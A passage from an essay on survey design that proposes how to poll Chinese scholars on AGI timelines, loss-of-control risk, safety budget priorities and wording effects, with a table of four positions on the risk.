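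A survey that measures probability needs to ask separately how likely AGI is by a certain date and what would happen if it were built. A scholar who gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and loss of control a 5% chance after that arrives at the same overall risk, 2%, as one who answers 10% and 20%. But the first has more reason to want rules for AGI, and the second has more reason to watch for signs that it is coming. Zeng and Sun asked when strong AI would arrive and whether it posed an existential risk, but not how probable that risk was.

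For severity, participants could say which outcome they think would most likely follow a loss of control, from repairable damage to human extinction. For priority, they could divide 100 units of a safety budget among privacy, fraud, unemployment, misuse for weapons and loss of control. They should also say whether they think American companies and officials exploit warnings of extinction. These answers would distinguish the four positions.

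| Position | Chance of losing control by 2050 | Harm if it happens | Share of the budget | Do Americans exploit the warnings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and urgent | Substantial | Extreme | Large | Yes or no |
| Real but remote | Small | Extreme | Small | Yes or no |
| A tool of power | Any answer | Any answer | Any answer | Yes |
| Not a serious prospect | Close to zero | Any answer | Almost none | Yes or no |

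Gao Qiqi has both signed warnings and criticised American dominance of AI, so a poll would need separate questions, rather than a single choice of position, to record both of his views.

The poll could test the effect of wording by asking half of the participants about 失控 (loss of control), with the strict definition printed beside it, and the other half about 生存性风险 (existential risk). A large difference between the halves would mean that the poll was partly measuring reactions to the wording. Participants also need a "don't know" option, because people without a settled view will often invent a number if the form requires one. Logogram found even three outspoken Chinese scientists "somewhat fuzzy" on the details of the risks they warned about.

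Dietterich's refusal suggests that sceptical and worried scholars should write the questions together. If Zeng drafted them alone, sceptics might see the survey as a campaign and not respond, and worried scholars might do the same if Su or Dong Ting drafted them. A questionnaire that both sides agreed on before anyone saw the answers would be harder to refuse or to dismiss afterwards. Researchers could then put the same questions to the same lists every year. In 2023 a repeated poll might have shown whether Xi's first initiative changed scholars' opinions or only their willingness to state them, and in 2026 it could have done the same for the Hugging Face break-in.
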